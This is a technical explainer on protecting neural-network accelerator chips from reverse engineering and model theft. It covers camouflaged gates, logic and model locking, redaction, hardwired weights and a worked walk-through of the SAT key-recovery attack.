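# Circuit obfuscation for AI chips: protecting neural network hardware against reverse engineering and model theft

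## What an AI chip holds and who might take it

Circuit obfuscation means designing a chip so that someone who has the chip or its design files cannot easily work out what it does or make a usable copy. Engineers developed it for ordinary digital circuits, and researchers have since adapted it to accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that run neural networks. Accelerators give a thief more to steal because they often hold a valuable trained model as well as a valuable circuit.

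Camouflaging disguises individual logic gates so that a microscope image does not reveal their function. Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit work correctly only with a secret key, and model locking makes a neural network's accuracy depend on such a key. Other schemes store the model's numbers in scrambled form. *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, describes the technique's first decade as a series of "cat and mouse" games, with new attacks breaking old locks and prompting new locks.

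### Weights, layers and a small sum

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small units, the neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

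Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the bias is 4. The products are 1 and −3, and adding them to the bias gives 2. A common choice of *f*, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output is 2. Multiplying an input by its weight and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate operation, and running a network consists mostly of an enormous number of these operations.

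If the two weights are swapped, the products become −2 and 1.5, and the output becomes 3.5. The answer is wrong because the weights are in the wrong places, even though their values haven't changed. Several defences for AI chips have essentially this effect for anyone who lacks the key.

Training finds the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are good. Large models have many weights. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of about 174 billion for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020.

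### Where the arithmetic happens

Most accelerators multiply in a systolic array, a grid of identical multiply-accumulate units, each wired to its neighbours. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes the process in Google's accelerator, the TPU. The chip first loads weights from memory into the grid. It then streams the input data through, and each unit multiplies, adds, and passes its result to the next, without accessing memory until the whole matrix multiplication is finished. The grid measures 128 by 128 units in older TPUs and 256 by 256 in the newest, or 65,536 units working at once.

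Most models' weights don't fit on the chip. Goldstein and colleagues point out that even models for mobile phones outgrow the small, fast memory inside the phone's neural processor. The weights are therefore stored in separate memory chips (DRAM) and cross a set of wires, the memory bus, each time the accelerator needs them. These transfers are slow, and they are exposed because someone with physical access to the device can attach instruments to the wires. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) states that this reliance on untrusted external memory and buses leaves conventional accelerators open to model theft and tampering.

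Some designs avoid moving the weights by multiplying inside the memory array that stores them, which is called in-memory computing. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. Each memory cell holds a weight as an electrical conductance, the inputs arrive as voltages along the rows, and the currents add up along the columns. A converter at the foot of each column turns the total current into a digital number. If the cells are non-volatile, they keep their contents without power. The device can then restart without reloading the model, but the weights also stay in the chip while it is switched off.

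The start-up Taalas went further and built the weights into the silicon. *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic, February 2026) announced its first chip, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model as a fixed part of the circuit. Changing the model means manufacturing a new chip, which takes about two months. A Russian-language news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), says that the chipmaker AMD has completed its purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, $1.4 billion of it conditional, and plans to use the technology alongside its own accelerators. AMD has not said which products will use it.

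### From design files to customer

Few companies that design chips also manufacture them. The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues describes the usual process. Designers write a specification, and software turns it into a netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and the wires between them. More software turns the netlist into a layout, which gives the exact shape of every feature on every layer of the chip. The layout files go to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. Another company often tests and packages the chip before it goes on sale.

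OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took this route. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures it. Chip designers have little choice of manufacturer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC alone makes almost every leading AI chip.

The research literature assumes an "untrusted" foundry because the designer wants a chip that stays safe even if someone at the factory is dishonest. If the design is locked, the designer adds the extra gates before sending out the layout, and the key is loaded after manufacture. The owner or the customer usually loads the model later still, as data. A foundry that makes a conventional accelerator may therefore see every gate but none of the model's weights.

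### Four secrets

It helps to keep apart four things that an owner might want to hide.

- **The accelerator's circuit.** The systolic array is a well-known idea, but much of what surrounds it is not public. Goldstein and colleagues could describe their defence only in principle for processors from Arm, Samsung and Google, because the details of the units that fetch and unpack the weights are unpublished.
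- **The model's layer structure.** This means how many layers there are, of what kind, and how many neurons each one has.
- **The weights.**
- **The key**, if there is one, that unlocks the circuit or the model.

Hiding one of these does not necessarily hide the others. *Hermes Attack* (2021) recovered entire models from the unencrypted traffic on the link between a computer and its graphics processor, as *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recounts. The attack did not require knowledge of the processor's proprietary circuits, so disguising every gate in the chip would not protect the weights from it.

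Encrypting that traffic helps protect the weights but may not hide the layer structure. The accelerator still requests data from particular memory addresses in a particular order, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that this pattern can reveal details of the layers even when the data itself is unreadable.

Model locking deliberately leaves some information unprotected. In *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the owner may publish the layer structure and all the weights in locked form, and protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret. If a key unlocks only the accelerator's circuit, a thief who obtains it learns how the hardware works but learns nothing directly about a model stored in external memory.

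A hard-wired chip removes the separation, because anyone who reads the circuit also reads the weights. This wasn't a concern for Taalas's first product, which hard-wires Llama 3.1 8B, a model that is free to download. Bajic also announced plans to hard-wire a frontier language model. If the weights of such a model were private, the chip's layout files would still contain them.

Language models add a few more items to the list. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which proposes adding reconfigurable logic to accelerators, lists data describing how the designers compressed the weights, the chip's internal control code, and the working memory that holds prompts, which belong to the user rather than the model's owner.

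### Who the attackers are

How useful a defence is depends on what the attacker starts with. The table covers the main cases for a chip or model with a secret key. It leaves out reading the key directly from a working chip, because most of the schemes assume that nobody can do this.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can query | What they can probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The full layout, and from it the locked netlist; the weights only if they are part of the circuit | Nothing at first; a working chip once it buys one | The chips it makes, before anyone loads a key |
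| Buyer of a working chip | The netlist, after taking a chip apart and imaging it; weights and addresses on the memory bus, unless the designer has protected them | The chip, with any inputs and as often as they like | The bus, power use and electromagnetic emission |
| Finder of a switched-off device | The circuit, after imaging; whatever non-volatile memory still holds | Nothing useful if the key vanished with the power; otherwise the same as a buyer | Stored weights, for example at the converters that read the memory array |
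| Holder of the published locked model only | The layer structure and every locked weight | Nothing, except their own copy with guessed keys | Nothing |

Researchers usually assume that the foundry, like a buyer, can get a working chip on the open market, in addition to having the design files. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption. Such a chip is an oracle, meaning that the attacker can put in chosen inputs and see the correct outputs. The SAT attack, which uses a logic solver to eliminate wrong keys, depends on an oracle. The paper also assumes that the chip's built-in test wiring remains usable, so that the attacker can feed inputs straight to the locked blocks. This second assumption favors the attacker, since a chip without usable test wiring is harder to attack.

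Someone who finds a device is a particular worry for in-memory computing. Huang and colleagues consider one attacker who reads out the stored weights and programs them into another chip, and another who runs the device, collects its inputs and outputs, and trains a copy from them. The second attack needs far less equipment but still takes a good deal of computing. Their defense against it includes a key held only in volatile memory, so it is lost when the power goes off. Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson (2023) give a military example in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, citing reports that Iran captured a US drone by jamming its sensors and feeding it false GPS coordinates.

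The attacker who has only the published model comes from work on model locking. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed putting a locked model on a public sharing platform, where anyone could download it but only chips with the right key could run it properly. This attacker is the weakest in the table, so a defence tested only against it has not been tested much. Li and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can also query a working chip or cloud service and has a small part of the training data.

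Papers in this area often sort attackers by access instead. *SoK*, by Potluri and Koushanfar, defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker as one who sees the whole model, and a grey-box attacker as one who has something in between, such as a power trace. It also distinguishes exact theft from approximate theft. A thief who wants to sell a competing product may be satisfied with a nearly correct copy, which makes the model harder to defend.

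### Why owners care

The obvious reason to steal a model is money. Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost over $100 million to train. The most expensive training run has become roughly ten times costlier since then, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates that spread the cost of the hardware over its useful life.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of both the final run and the experiments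 that led to that model. They do not get the training data, the code or the knowledge of what failed, which they would want for building the next one.

These figures describe the largest models, which mostly run in data centres. The networks inside cameras and phones are much cheaper, but their owners still have to collect and label data, pay for days or weeks of computing, and find people who know how to do this work. Someone who copies the chip gets the benefit of all this without paying for it.

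Theft can also make other attacks easier. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, and can search in private for inputs that cause a mistake or a harmful answer. The same search against a remote service takes many queries, which the owner might notice. Li and colleagues add that someone who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and pass the model on. Weights can also leak information about people. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that a model may reveal some of the private data used to train it.

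### Watermarks, encryption and obfuscation

Obfuscation is not the only way to protect a model, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

A watermark is a hidden signature in a model's weights or outputs. If the owner finds a suspected copy, they can check it for the signature and use that as evidence. But the watermark doesn't stop the copy from working as well as the original. Because the owner has to find the copy first, watermarks are of some use against a company that sells products openly, but very little use against a thief who runs the model in private.

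Encryption makes the weights look like random data, which is useless without the key. But an ordinary accelerator cannot multiply by encrypted weights, so the chip has to decrypt them first. Decryption takes time and energy, and it leaves the true weights somewhere inside the device, where they can leak through a side channel such as power use. The problem is worse for in-memory computing. Huang and colleagues point out that the memory cells do the arithmetic with whatever they hold, so they must hold the raw weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computing without decrypting, but Li and colleagues judge that it requires too much computation for almost any practical use with AI models.

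Obfuscation is meant to avoid the decryption step by using the key in the computation itself. In the single-neuron example, the owner would store the weights in the swapped order, and one bit of the key would determine which weight the hardware matches with each input. The output is 2 with the correct bit and 3.5 with the wrong one. The hardware needs only a little extra circuitry, and the weights in memory stay in the swapped order.

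Model locking is less secure than encryption. A good cipher hides everything about the weights except how many there are, whereas locking leaves the swapped neuron's weights, 0.5 and −1, visible and hides only their order. The "guaranteed security" that Li and colleagues attribute to model locking holds only if the attacker can neither read the key nor work it out from the locked weights and some well-chosen queries. An owner can also use both methods, as Goldstein and colleagues propose, keeping the model scrambled inside the processor and encrypting whatever crosses the memory bus.

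## Reading a chip under a microscope, and disguised gates

A chip's buyer does not get its design files but can recover the circuit by taking the chip apart and photographing it layer by layer. This produces a netlist much like the one a foundry could extract from the layout. Camouflaging is meant to leave gaps in that netlist. How much this protects the design depends on how well attackers can read a chip.

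### From silicon to netlist

A chip's transistors sit on the surface of the silicon, under a stack of metal wiring layers. Short vertical plugs (vias) connect each layer to the next. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of hardware reverse-engineering research and describes five stages in turning a chip into a netlist.

The analyst first prepares the sample by removing the package, which is usually plastic, and stripping the chip one layer at a time with chemicals, polishing or ion beams. Many analysts cut straight through a separate chip beforehand to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. Keeping the surface flat and stopping at the right depth is difficult. Polishing too deep in one corner destroys that part of the circuit, and the analyst then needs another chip.

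The next step is to image each layer with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope covers only a small area at a time, so the image of each layer is a grid of overlapping tiles. A big AI chip measures about 800 square millimetres, so at 10 nanometres per pixel a single layer comes to about 8 trillion pixels.

Software stitches the tiles together by matching their overlaps, then lines up the layers so that each via meets the right wires above and below it.

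Segmentation software turns the images into labelled shapes by identifying which pixels belong to a wire, a via or a transistor. It can also search for whole gates, because designers build digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made layouts that recur across the chip. Much recent work uses machine learning, but a model trained on images of one chip often does badly on another because shapes, materials and image quality differ.

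The last stage is netlist extraction, in which software follows every wire from cell to cell and records what connects to what.

The result is an unlabeled "sea of gates". A thief may be able to manufacture a copy without understanding it, but anyone who wants to learn how the accelerator works still has to find out which gates form an adder, which form a register, and what the whole circuit computes. Karadağ and colleagues found that most research on netlists deals with the early part of this work, and that experts still do the final interpretation by hand.

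Errors are a serious problem throughout. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and a slightly blurred image can merge two wires. According to Karadağ and colleagues, a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip, yet almost all published methods for analysing netlists assume an error-free netlist.

### How far the published research reaches

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, such as 28 nm, although the number no longer measures any particular part of the transistor. Smaller numbers mean newer generations and denser chips.

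Karadağ and colleagues analysed 187 peer-reviewed papers, 87 of which are about reading chips. Most of the chip generations stated in these papers are between 180 nm and 28 nm, which chipmakers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel introduced around 2012. None covers the newest type, the gate-all-around transistor, which reached production around 2022.

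The team also tried to rerun the published work. They found 30 sets of public software or data, five of which they could no longer obtain. All 20 of the available tools ran, but only six ran without repair, and the team reproduced the key results for seven of the 30. Most attempts ended because the original images, netlists or scoring programs were missing, so the low figure doesn't mean that the other methods fail. It mainly reflects how little a newcomer can build on, and it covers work on netlists and programmable chips as well as imaging.

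Someone may be able to read a leading AI chip without having published the work. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and the people who use it most work in national security and supply-chain checking, where they have reasons not to publish. Among papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10 percent released their software or data, as did 7 percent of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19 percent of the rest. The survey also leaves out technical reports and anything not in English. Companies such as TechInsights take new chips apart commercially, so imaging modern transistors is clearly possible. Tracing every wire on a chip is much harder than photographing a sample area, however, and public sources don't establish whether anyone has done it for a leading accelerator.

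An attacker may not need to read every wire. The units of a systolic array are identical, so reading one is enough. The less regular blocks around the array, such as the units that fetch and unpack weights, are the parts worth studying. A designer who worries about a foreign intelligence service should therefore assume that it can get the netlist. A recent manufacturing process probably offers some protection against a small competitor, at least until the tools improve.

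### Gates that look alike

Camouflaging targets the segmentation stage. The designer replaces some standard cells with ones that look identical in an image but compute different functions.

One way to disguise a gate is to use dummy contacts. A contact is the plug that joins a transistor to the first layer of wiring. Every version of the camouflaged cell has contacts in the same places. Some are dummies, which look like real contacts from above but contain a thin layer of insulation and connect nothing.

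Another way to disguise a gate is to change the threshold voltage of its transistors, the voltage at which they switch on. Manufacturers set this voltage by adding tiny amounts of other elements to the silicon. Two cells with the same shapes can then behave as different gates, because some transistors in one of them never switch on, or never switch off. Ordinary microscope images show the shapes but not these small chemical differences. Specialised techniques can reveal them, so the method makes the gate harder, but not impossible, to read.

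Suppose that each camouflaged cell could be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR gate. Their outputs are as follows.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 (either way round) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *n* such cells, there are 3ⁿ possible circuits. Ten cells give 59,049, and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is far too many to build or simulate one by one, so camouflaging looks very strong by this measure.

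It matters much less if the attacker also has a working chip. Suppose one camouflaged cell takes inputs *x* and *y*, and a second takes the first cell's output and another input, *z*. The attacker can observe only the second cell's output. There are nine candidate circuits, and in this example the true one is a NAND followed by a NOR.

The attacker sets all three inputs to 0 and the chip returns 0. Six of the nine candidates would have returned 1, which leaves NAND–NOR, NOR–NOR and XOR–XOR. The attacker then changes *y* to 1 and keeps the other inputs at 0. The chip returns 0 again. NOR–NOR and XOR–XOR would both have returned 1, so the two queries have identified the circuit as NAND–NOR.

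In a larger circuit, a logic solver picks inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree. The number of queries depends on how easily the attacker can control and observe each gate, and it can be far smaller than 3ⁿ. If the attacker could directly reach the inputs and outputs of a hundred camouflaged cells, the same two input patterns, 0 and 0 followed by 0 and 1, would identify all of them at once.

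Identifying the camouflaged gates is the same problem as breaking a locked circuit. In a model of the circuit, the attacker can replace each camouflaged cell with all three possible gates and a selector that uses two key bits to choose one gate's output, for example 00 for NAND, 01 for NOR and 10 for XOR. This turns *n* camouflaged cells into an unknown key of 2*n* bits, and the SAT attack on logic locking works on it unchanged.

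One advantage of camouflaging over locking is that there is no stored key for an attacker to read out of memory. But every copy of the chip has the same secret, and the owner can't change it after someone finds it. Camouflaged cells also take up more room, because a cell that might be an XOR needs enough transistors for one even when it is only a NAND.

The solver needs an accurate netlist. If the attacker has misread a single wire, there may be no combination of gates that matches the real chip's behavior, and the solver will then eliminate every candidate, including the right one. The image errors that Karadağ and colleagues describe therefore help the defender somewhat, though an attacker with more copies of the chip can recheck the wiring.

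Camouflaging an accelerator's multiply-accumulate units makes little sense, because the attacker already knows that they multiply and add, and has thousands of identical copies to compare. The control logic is a better candidate. On a conventional chip, camouflaging does not protect the weights, because they are not stored in the gates.

### Keeping part of the circuit from the foundry

Camouflaging is also no use against the foundry, which has to know which contacts are real in order to make them.

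Split manufacturing divides a chip's fabrication between two foundries. The first makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, which need the most advanced equipment. The second, which the designer trusts, adds the upper wiring layers. The first foundry therefore has all the gates but lacks many of the connections between them.

In split manufacturing, a dishonest foundry can guess some of the missing connections. Design software places gates that work together close to each other to keep the wires short, and analysts already use this closeness to sort an unlabelled netlist into its functional blocks. The foundry could use the same clue to work out which loose wire ends belong together. Split manufacturing also doesn't protect a chip once it is on sale, since a buyer can photograph all of the layers.

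It is also hard to arrange. Collini, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) note in *ARIANNA* that it demands a lot of manufacturing expertise. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, so a designer of one would have to find a second plant that could take TSMC's half-finished wafers and align new wiring with the existing layers.

Collini and colleagues work on an alternative called redaction, which needs only one foundry. The designer replaces a sensitive block of the circuit with programmable logic, a small embedded version of the configurable chips known as FPGAs. The foundry manufactures this area blank. After the chip comes back, the designer or the customer loads a file, called the bitstream, that makes the area behave like the missing block.

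The basic element of programmable logic is the lookup table. A table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can act as any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions, compared with three for the camouflaged cell in the earlier example. The wiring between the tables is also programmable, so the foundry can't see how the parts connect either.

This flexibility takes up a lot of space, and redaction adds more overhead than logic locking. The design tool ARIANNA helps choose which blocks to redact, then tailors the programmable area to them. In Collini and colleagues' tests, tailoring cut the overhead by a factor of up to 3.3 compared with a standard design. Even so, redacting a whole systolic array would probably add too much overhead, so an owner would have to choose a few blocks of control logic.

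The bitstream is in effect a very long key, and researchers have attacked it much as they attack other keys. Collini and colleagues review several attempts. Attacks that look for the exact bitstream have succeeded on small and medium test circuits or on the simpler kinds of programmable area. An attack called FuncTeller reconstructs approximately what the hidden block does without looking for the bitstream, and it works however complicated the programmable area is. Another attack, MANTIS, uses machine learning to recover approximate bitstreams, with error rates of 10 to 20 percent. An approximate copy is probably worthless if the block calculates memory addresses, but it might be good enough for a neural network if the block rounds numbers.

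All of these attacks need the scan chain, the chip's built-in test wiring. Collini and colleagues assume that the designer disables it after testing, by blowing fuses or adding a lock, and conclude that this makes the attacks infeasible. Xu and colleagues assumed the opposite in their work on accelerators. The same redacted circuit can therefore count as secure in one paper and broken in another.

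A buyer can also try to obtain the bitstream itself. Most programmable logic loses its configuration when the power goes off, so it must reload the bitstream at every start. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers usually get the bitstreams of commercial FPGAs by tapping the connection used for loading or copying the memory chip, and that the encryption meant to prevent this has often failed. Redaction is a good defence against a foundry that never obtains a working device, but against a buyer it is only as good as the protection of the stored bitstream.

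### When the weights are the circuit

In Taalas's first chip, the HC1, the weights are part of the circuit that an attacker would read. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the chip stores them in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it prints the chip's layers. Only two metal layers have to change for a new model. Bajic told the site that a single transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication, but would not explain how.

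Keeping the method secret may slow an attacker down, but probably only once. Someone who works out how the layout represents a weight can use that knowledge on every later model built on the same platform. If only two layers differ between models, the attacker needs to read only those two.

Two research designs that do explain their methods show how directly an attacker can read the weights from a netlist. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Fang Li, 2025) proposes replacing general multipliers with circuits that each multiply by one fixed number. To multiply an input by 0.375, the chip adds a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Taking a quarter or an eighth of a binary number only requires shifting its digits by two or three places, which takes wires but no gates. One adder of about 16 gates can thus replace a multiplier of about 250. An attacker who has the netlist finds an adder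 with one input shifted by two places and the other by three, and can read the weight as 0.25 + 0.125.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights entirely into the wiring. A four-bit weight can take 16 values, so each neuron has 16 regions, one per value. A wire takes each input to the region for its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once by its value, because *ax*₁ + *ax*₂ is the same as *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂). A neuron with 2,880 inputs therefore needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. To find a weight, an attacker only has to see which region the wire runs to.

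Liu and colleagues place these wires in four of the upper metal layers to save money, because the 16 chips that hold their 120-billion-parameter model can then share 60 of the 70 masks used to print them. The design uses a 5 nm process, which published reverse engineering has hardly touched. But upper layers are coarser, and the wires that hold the weights are wide enough to print with older equipment, at roughly the scale of the finest wires on a 28 nm chip. Existing methods may therefore be able to read the weights. However, the layout would suit split manufacturing unusually well, since a foundry that made only the shared layers would never have the weights.

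Fang Li estimates that reading such a 28 nm chip would take three to six months, specialist staff, and equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The paper's headline claim is that hardwiring raises the cost of theft to "over $50,000". That would cover only five to ten days of rental, so it looks too low by Li's own figures. None of these numbers comes from a real attack, and Li tested the idea on a small FPGA without making a chip. The design also relies on a generation of manufacturing that academic researchers know well.

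For models that cost more than $50 million to train, Li recommends extra protection such as physical unclonable functions, which derive a secret from random variation between chips, and secure boot, which checks a device's software as it starts. Neither would hide the weights from a microscope unless the chip also used the secret to unscramble them. Li also acknowledges that weights that never change produce the same pattern of power use each time, so they might leak without anyone opening the chip.

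Hardwiring stops someone from copying the model as a file, which is an improvement over storing the weights unencrypted in memory. But it also puts the weights permanently into a chip that people can buy, steal or find discarded.

An attacker might not have to read the chip perfectly. One wrong wire can break a control circuit, but a neural network often still works when some of its weights are slightly off. Misreading one weight in a thousand on the HC1 would make 8 million weights wrong. Whether the copied model still worked would depend on how large the errors were and whether they were scattered or concentrated in one damaged area.

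Large models are harder to steal this way because they don't fit on one chip. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, would take around 35 of Taalas's cards. Each would hold a different part of the model, so a thief would have to get and read them all. The chips may also be hard to get. Taalas has offered its first model as an online service, and AMD (2026) announced plans to combine the technology with its Instinct graphics processors in larger systems, which would mostly run in data centres. For a private model, the more worrying attacker is probably someone at the foundry or the chip company, who has the layout files and so wouldn't need a microscope.

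Neither Bajic's announcement nor The Next Platform's article describes any protection for the weights. The HC1 doesn't need any because its model is public, but a chip with a private model would. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, could provide partial protection. The HC1 accepts these and keeps them in ordinary on-chip memory that loses its contents without power, so an owner could build a public model into the silicon and load the valuable adjustments later, much as redaction does with logic. If the base model were itself secret, the owner could instead fix the weights in a scrambled order and add selectors controlled by a key, as in the earlier example of the swapped neuron. The weights would then be only as safe as the key, and the extra circuitry would use up some of the space and power that hardwiring saves.

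## Locking the accelerator's circuits with a key

Unlike redaction, logic locking leaves the original circuit in place and adds gates that corrupt its output without the right key. The designer stores the key in tamper-resistant memory on the finished chip.

The web page *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, by one of the inventors of the main attack on locking, traces the idea to EPIC, a 2008 proposal by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov. They wanted to stop a dishonest foundry from making and selling extra chips, which would have no key and so wouldn't work. Locking should also hinder anyone trying to understand the design, since the netlist no longer shows exactly what the circuit computes.

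### Key gates

The simplest locks use XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The designer cuts a wire, puts an XOR gate in the gap, and connects the gate's spare input to the key memory. If the key bit is 0, the gate passes the wire's signal unchanged, and if the bit is 1, the gate flips it. The designer can also use an XNOR gate, which does the opposite.

Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, give a very small example with two inputs and two key bits. The original circuit outputs 1 only when *x*₀ is 0 and *x*₁ is 1, which takes an inverter and an AND gate. One way to get the locked behaviour they describe is to replace the inverter with an XOR gate controlled by key bit *k*₀, and to add an XNOR gate controlled by *k*₁ at the output:

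*y* = ((*x*₀ XOR *k*₀) AND *x*₁) XNOR *k*₁

The right key is 11. In the table, bold marks the wrong outputs.

| Input *x*₀*x*₁ | Key 11 (right) | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 10 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** |

The XOR gate here needs a key bit of 1 because it replaces the inverter. If designers inserted key gates only into bare wires, every XOR would need a 0 and every XNOR a 1, so anyone with the netlist could read the key from the gate types.

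### The SAT attack, round by round

*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) introduced the attack that has shaped the field since. The attacker needs the locked netlist, a working chip, and a SAT solver, which is a program that either finds values satisfying every condition in a list of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

1. The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked circuit that share an input but have separate keys. The solver looks for an input and two keys that make the copies' outputs differ. At least one of the two keys must be wrong, so this is a *distinguishing input*.
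2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The attacker adds a condition that any key the solver considers from now on must reproduce this output. The condition rules out every key that gets the input wrong, including keys the solver never looked at.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no distinguishing input is left, then takes any key that meets all the conditions.

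In symbols, if *F*(*X*, *K*) is the locked circuit's output for input *X* and key *K*, the solver has to find *X*, *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ such that

*F*(*X*, *K*ₐ) ≠ *F*(*X*, *K*ᵦ), and *F*(*X*ⱼ, *K*ₐ) = *F*(*X*ⱼ, *K*ᵦ) = *Y*ⱼ for every earlier query *X*ⱼ with answer *Y*ⱼ.

The key the attack returns always makes the circuit behave correctly. The correct key matches the chip's output on every query, so the attack never eliminates it. If another remaining key gave a different output from the correct key on some input, that input would be a distinguishing input and the attack would not have stopped. The returned key may still differ from the one stored in the chip, because more than one key can unlock the circuit.

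In the two-bit example, suppose the solver first picks the input 00. The chip returns 0. Keys 00 and 10 would both have returned 1, so only keys 01 and 11 remain. These two keys agree on inputs 00 and 10, so the solver has to pick input 01 or 11 next. Either input rules out key 01, which leaves 11 as the correct key. Every input in the table rules out two of the three wrong keys, so two queries are enough whichever input comes first.

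Attackers can break larger locks nearly as fast. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, computed exactly how many keys remained possible after each query. One test used an eight-bit adder with a 24-bit key, which has about 16.8 million possible values. Placing the key gates close enough to interfere with one another is meant to stop an attacker from isolating single key bits. With the gates placed this way, 131,072 keys remained after the first random query, 48 after the third, and one after the eighth. With the gates placed randomly, the number stopped falling at 8,192 because all of those keys make the adder work, which means 13 of the 24 key bits added no protection.

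Thornton also measured 70 published locked circuits. Some are multipliers, the circuits in the set most like an accelerator's arithmetic. For the multipliers with 64-bit keys, at most 42 random queries removed between 39 and all 64 bits of the attacker's uncertainty about the key.

### Error rates and the number of rounds

One way to resist the SAT attack is to make each query reveal less about the key. Liu and colleagues define two quantities to describe this. The **key error rate** of a wrong key is the share of all inputs for which it produces a wrong output. The **input error rate** of an input is the share of all wrong keys that produce a wrong output for it.

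In the example, keys 00 and 01 each give wrong outputs on half of the inputs and key 10 gives wrong outputs on all of them, so the average key error rate is 2/3. Each input produces a wrong output under two of the three wrong keys, so the average input error rate is also 2/3.

The two averages are equal for every lock. Imagine a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and a column for each of the *W* wrong keys, and put a mark wherever a key gets an input wrong. Suppose there are *M* marks in total. The average key error rate is the average share of marked cells in a column, and the average input error rate is the average share in a row. Both come to

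γ = *M* / (2ⁿ × *W*)

A query to a typical input exposes γ*W* wrong keys, and it eliminates fewer than that if earlier queries have already removed some of them. The attack has to eliminate all *W*. If λ is the number of rounds, its expected value is therefore

E[λ] ≥ *W* / (γ*W*) = 1/γ

In the example, 1/γ is 1.5, so the attack needs at least two rounds, as it turned out. If wrong keys fail on only one input in a million on average, the attack should need at least a million rounds.

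This lower bound shows that rare errors force an attacker to use many rounds, but an attack can also take many rounds when errors are frequent. For instance, a designer could put two locks on the same circuit, one that causes frequent errors and one that causes very rare ones. Most wrong keys would then cause frequent errors, but the attacker would still need many rounds to eliminate the second lock's wrong keys.

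The argument also assumes that the solver picks typical inputs, which it might not. Suppose every wrong key fails on the same single input and no other. Errors are then extremely rare, so the formula predicts 2ⁿ rounds. But the solver must pick that input first, because the keys disagree nowhere else, and that one query eliminates every wrong key. A safer calculation would replace the average error rate with the rate for the input that exposes the most wrong keys. The two calculations give the same answer if errors are spread evenly over the inputs, as in the earlier example.

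### Locks with rare errors, and keys that are nearly right

After 2015, many designers built locks in which a wrong key causes errors on only a few inputs. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) lists several, including Anti-SAT and SARLock, that let the SAT attack eliminate only one wrong key per round.

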